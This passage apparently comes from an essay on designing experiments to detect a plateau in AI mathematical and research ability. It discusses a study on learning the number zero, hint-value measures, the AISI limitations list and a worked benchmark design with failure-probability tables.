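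Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, ran a much smaller experiment of this type, on the number zero. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, using the digits 1 to 9. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. They then tested the models on problems that involve zero as a number, such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0.

Their main model had 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers first trained some copies on English web pages stripped of digits and mathematical symbols, to test whether language helps a learner reach a new concept, as some psychologists believe it does for children.

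No model solved the zero problems without seeing examples, but the models learned quickly once the researchers added some. With 64 examples among the 10,000, the model that knew English got more than 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples as the model that had learned no English. The researchers also left out each of the other digits in turn. Models coped best with missing digits in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9, which suggests that they could fill gaps between familiar numbers but not extend the pattern beyond them.

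This is weak evidence about today's systems, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Zeng and colleagues also tried two models with a billion parameters, which is still small, and both failed. They propose testing larger models and step-by-step reasoning next.

The task may also be unfair because a person who had never met zero could understand that 3 − 3 leaves nothing and still not guess that the correct answer is the symbol at the end of 10. People took about 2,400 years to get from the Babylonian placeholder to a formal definition of zero as a number. No human control group has taken this test, so the result cannot reveal a limit specific to AI. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) cites the experiment but treats whether language models can form new abstractions as an open question.

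Aenugu's own theory suggests another kind of test. She argues that people invent concepts because their memory is small and long calculations bore them. John Napier, for example, complained of tedious multiplications when he introduced logarithms. On this view a new concept r is worth having if it lowers the average cost of solving problems:

average of [C(X) − C(X, with r)] > 0

C(X) is the computation needed to solve problem X with existing ideas. Researchers could directly measure how much a new definition reduces C(X) by having one model propose the definition, giving it to a second model, and recording how much computation the second model saves on problems the first never saw. Gangloff's criterion for a real concept is that other people reuse it. Applying that criterion can take decades in mathematics, but testing reuse by models might give a first result in days.

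If Aenugu is right that constraints drive people to invent concepts, models with tight limits on computation should produce more reusable definitions than models with enough computation to solve a problem by brute force. She suspects, however, that scaling models up might not produce new abstractions without changes to how they work.

### Taking away the human's help

Testing whether AI needs a person to steer it requires a different experiment, because most famous results don't show what would have happened without the person. Researchers could rerun a solved problem with the same model and budget, once with the human's hints and once without. They would need a copy of the model from before the solution appeared, since later models may have been trained on it.

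The help a hint gives can be measured. In Gowers's measure, a hint of k bits is worth 2ᵏ attempts, so one that raises the success rate from one attempt in 1,000 to one in ten is worth 100 attempts, or between six and seven bits. Small interventions can also matter. When OpenAI's staff suggested retrying a promising strategy in the first batch of First Proof, they were choosing among the model's earlier attempts. Picking the right one of eight strategies would be worth three bits.

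Rerunning the work on the Riemann hypothesis in this way would be very expensive, but First Proof's problems are cheap to rerun and come with a description of the idea people used to solve them. For problem 3, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov wrote that the main step was noticing a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers whose sum is not negative. ProofCouncil passed without noticing the link, and the referees pointed out that it could have proved more by using it. A rerun that supplied only the name of the conjecture would show whether the AI needed just that hint or much more.

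Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that anyone judging a paper as human research should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. The remainder might include the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. He would apply the same subtraction to every paper, because nobody can reliably detect hidden use of AI from prose style.

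Guo wants to assign credit fairly, but his method could also test for a plateau. Researchers could take a fixed set of unpublished papers and repeat the subtraction with each new generation of models. If the remainder kept shrinking, AI would still be advancing. If it stopped shrinking at, say, the choice of definitions, that would be evidence for the theory version.

Hindsight can make a test of whether AI can reproduce a lemma too easy, because someone has to state the lemma first, and stating it may have been the hard part. A fair test would give the model only what the author knew at the start. It would also set a fixed budget, because a tool that needs $1 million to reproduce a step should not count as standard.

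### What the UK institute would count as progress

Mathematics is convenient for such tests, but a plateau might appear elsewhere first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about the obstacles between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which announces a report identifying eight limitations, describes six of them and the evidence that would show progress.

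| Limitation | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Wins in contests that only people can judge, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software, and signs in a model's reasoning that it is keeping itself on task |
| Complex environments | Success in field trials, such as running a real business |
| Reliability | Better scores on tests of long reasoning and of invented facts |
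| Adaptability | Better use of long contexts, and models that update their own parameters outside demonstrations |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that experiments confirm, and AI-written papers in top journals |

AISI's summary gives a doubling time of about seven months for time horizons and projects month-long tasks by 2030, but METR's latest figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months. The summary also cites a field trial by Anthropic in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit.

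These indicators are better at revealing progress than a halt. A model that won an essay prize would clearly have improved, but AISI sets no date or score by which continued failure would count as a plateau. Several indicators are also vulnerable to selective reporting. A company could submit hundreds of papers to journals and publicise only the one accepted. AISI mainly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models will be enough, so the list probably leaves out some of the obstacles sceptics consider most serious.

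### A worked design

An experiment aimed at a plateau could combine the best features of these tests. One round might work as follows:

1. Mathematicians contribute 120 problems that they have solved but not published. A separate panel sorts them into four bands of 30, according to whether a specialist would need days, weeks, months or years. Nobody tries the problems on AI first.
2. The newest AI systems and the previous generation attempt every problem without human help, once with a budget of $300 and once with $30,000.
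3. Specialists who have not seen the solutions attempt the same problems without AI.
4. The AI systems then try their failed problems again with one hint from the human solution.
5. The organisers publish every attempt, and judge the results by criteria they fixed in advance.

The third step is necessary because contributors submit only problems they have solved. Counting their solutions would automatically give people a perfect score and make AI look worse than it is. This step also takes the most work. If each of the 30 problems in a band took a specialist three months, that band alone would require seven and a half years of work.

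Grading would also take a lot of work, since First Proof used thirty referees for ten problems. For the longest proofs, the organisers could require a Lean version, so that people would only have to check the statement of the theorem.

Suppose that AI already solves most problems in the two lower bands. The organisers would then watch the "months" band over several generations.

| Result in the "months" band | What it would favour |
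|---|---|
| AI stays near zero at both budgets, while specialists solve some problems | A plateau due to a limit specific to AI |
| AI and specialists both solve almost nothing | A limit that may bind both, or problems in the wrong band |
| AI fails alone but often succeeds after one hint | The steering version |
| AI does much better with the larger budget | A barrier of cost, which cheaper computation could remove |
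| AI solves more with each generation | No plateau at this level |

A score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system with a true success rate of p still has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of failing all n problems.

| True success rate | No success in 30 problems | No success in 100 | No success in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | less than 0.01% | practically never |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | practically never |
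| 2% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

If a system fails all 30 problems in a test, a true success rate of about 10% is still just compatible with the result at the usual 5% threshold. That is a high rate for research, because a laboratory with such a system could try hundreds of open problems and solve dozens. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take failures on about 300 different problems. Trying the same 30 problems ten times each would not be a substitute, because a system that lacks the idea for a problem will probably lack it on every attempt.

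Comparing AI with people requires less data. Suppose specialists solve six of the 30 problems and AI solves none. If each of those six was equally likely to be solved by AI alone or by the specialists alone, the chance that the specialists solved them all would be only 1 in 64. With three problems, the chance would be 1 in 8, which is too high to support a conclusion.

Repeating the experiment matters more than any single score, because a plateau is a lasting halt in progress. A system's success rate in the "months" band might double with each generation, from 1% to 2% to 4%. If each generation were tested on 30 new problems, there would be about a 12% chance that all three scored zero, which would make rapid progress look like a plateau. If the rate doubled again to 8% in a fourth generation, the chance that all four scored zero would be about 1%.
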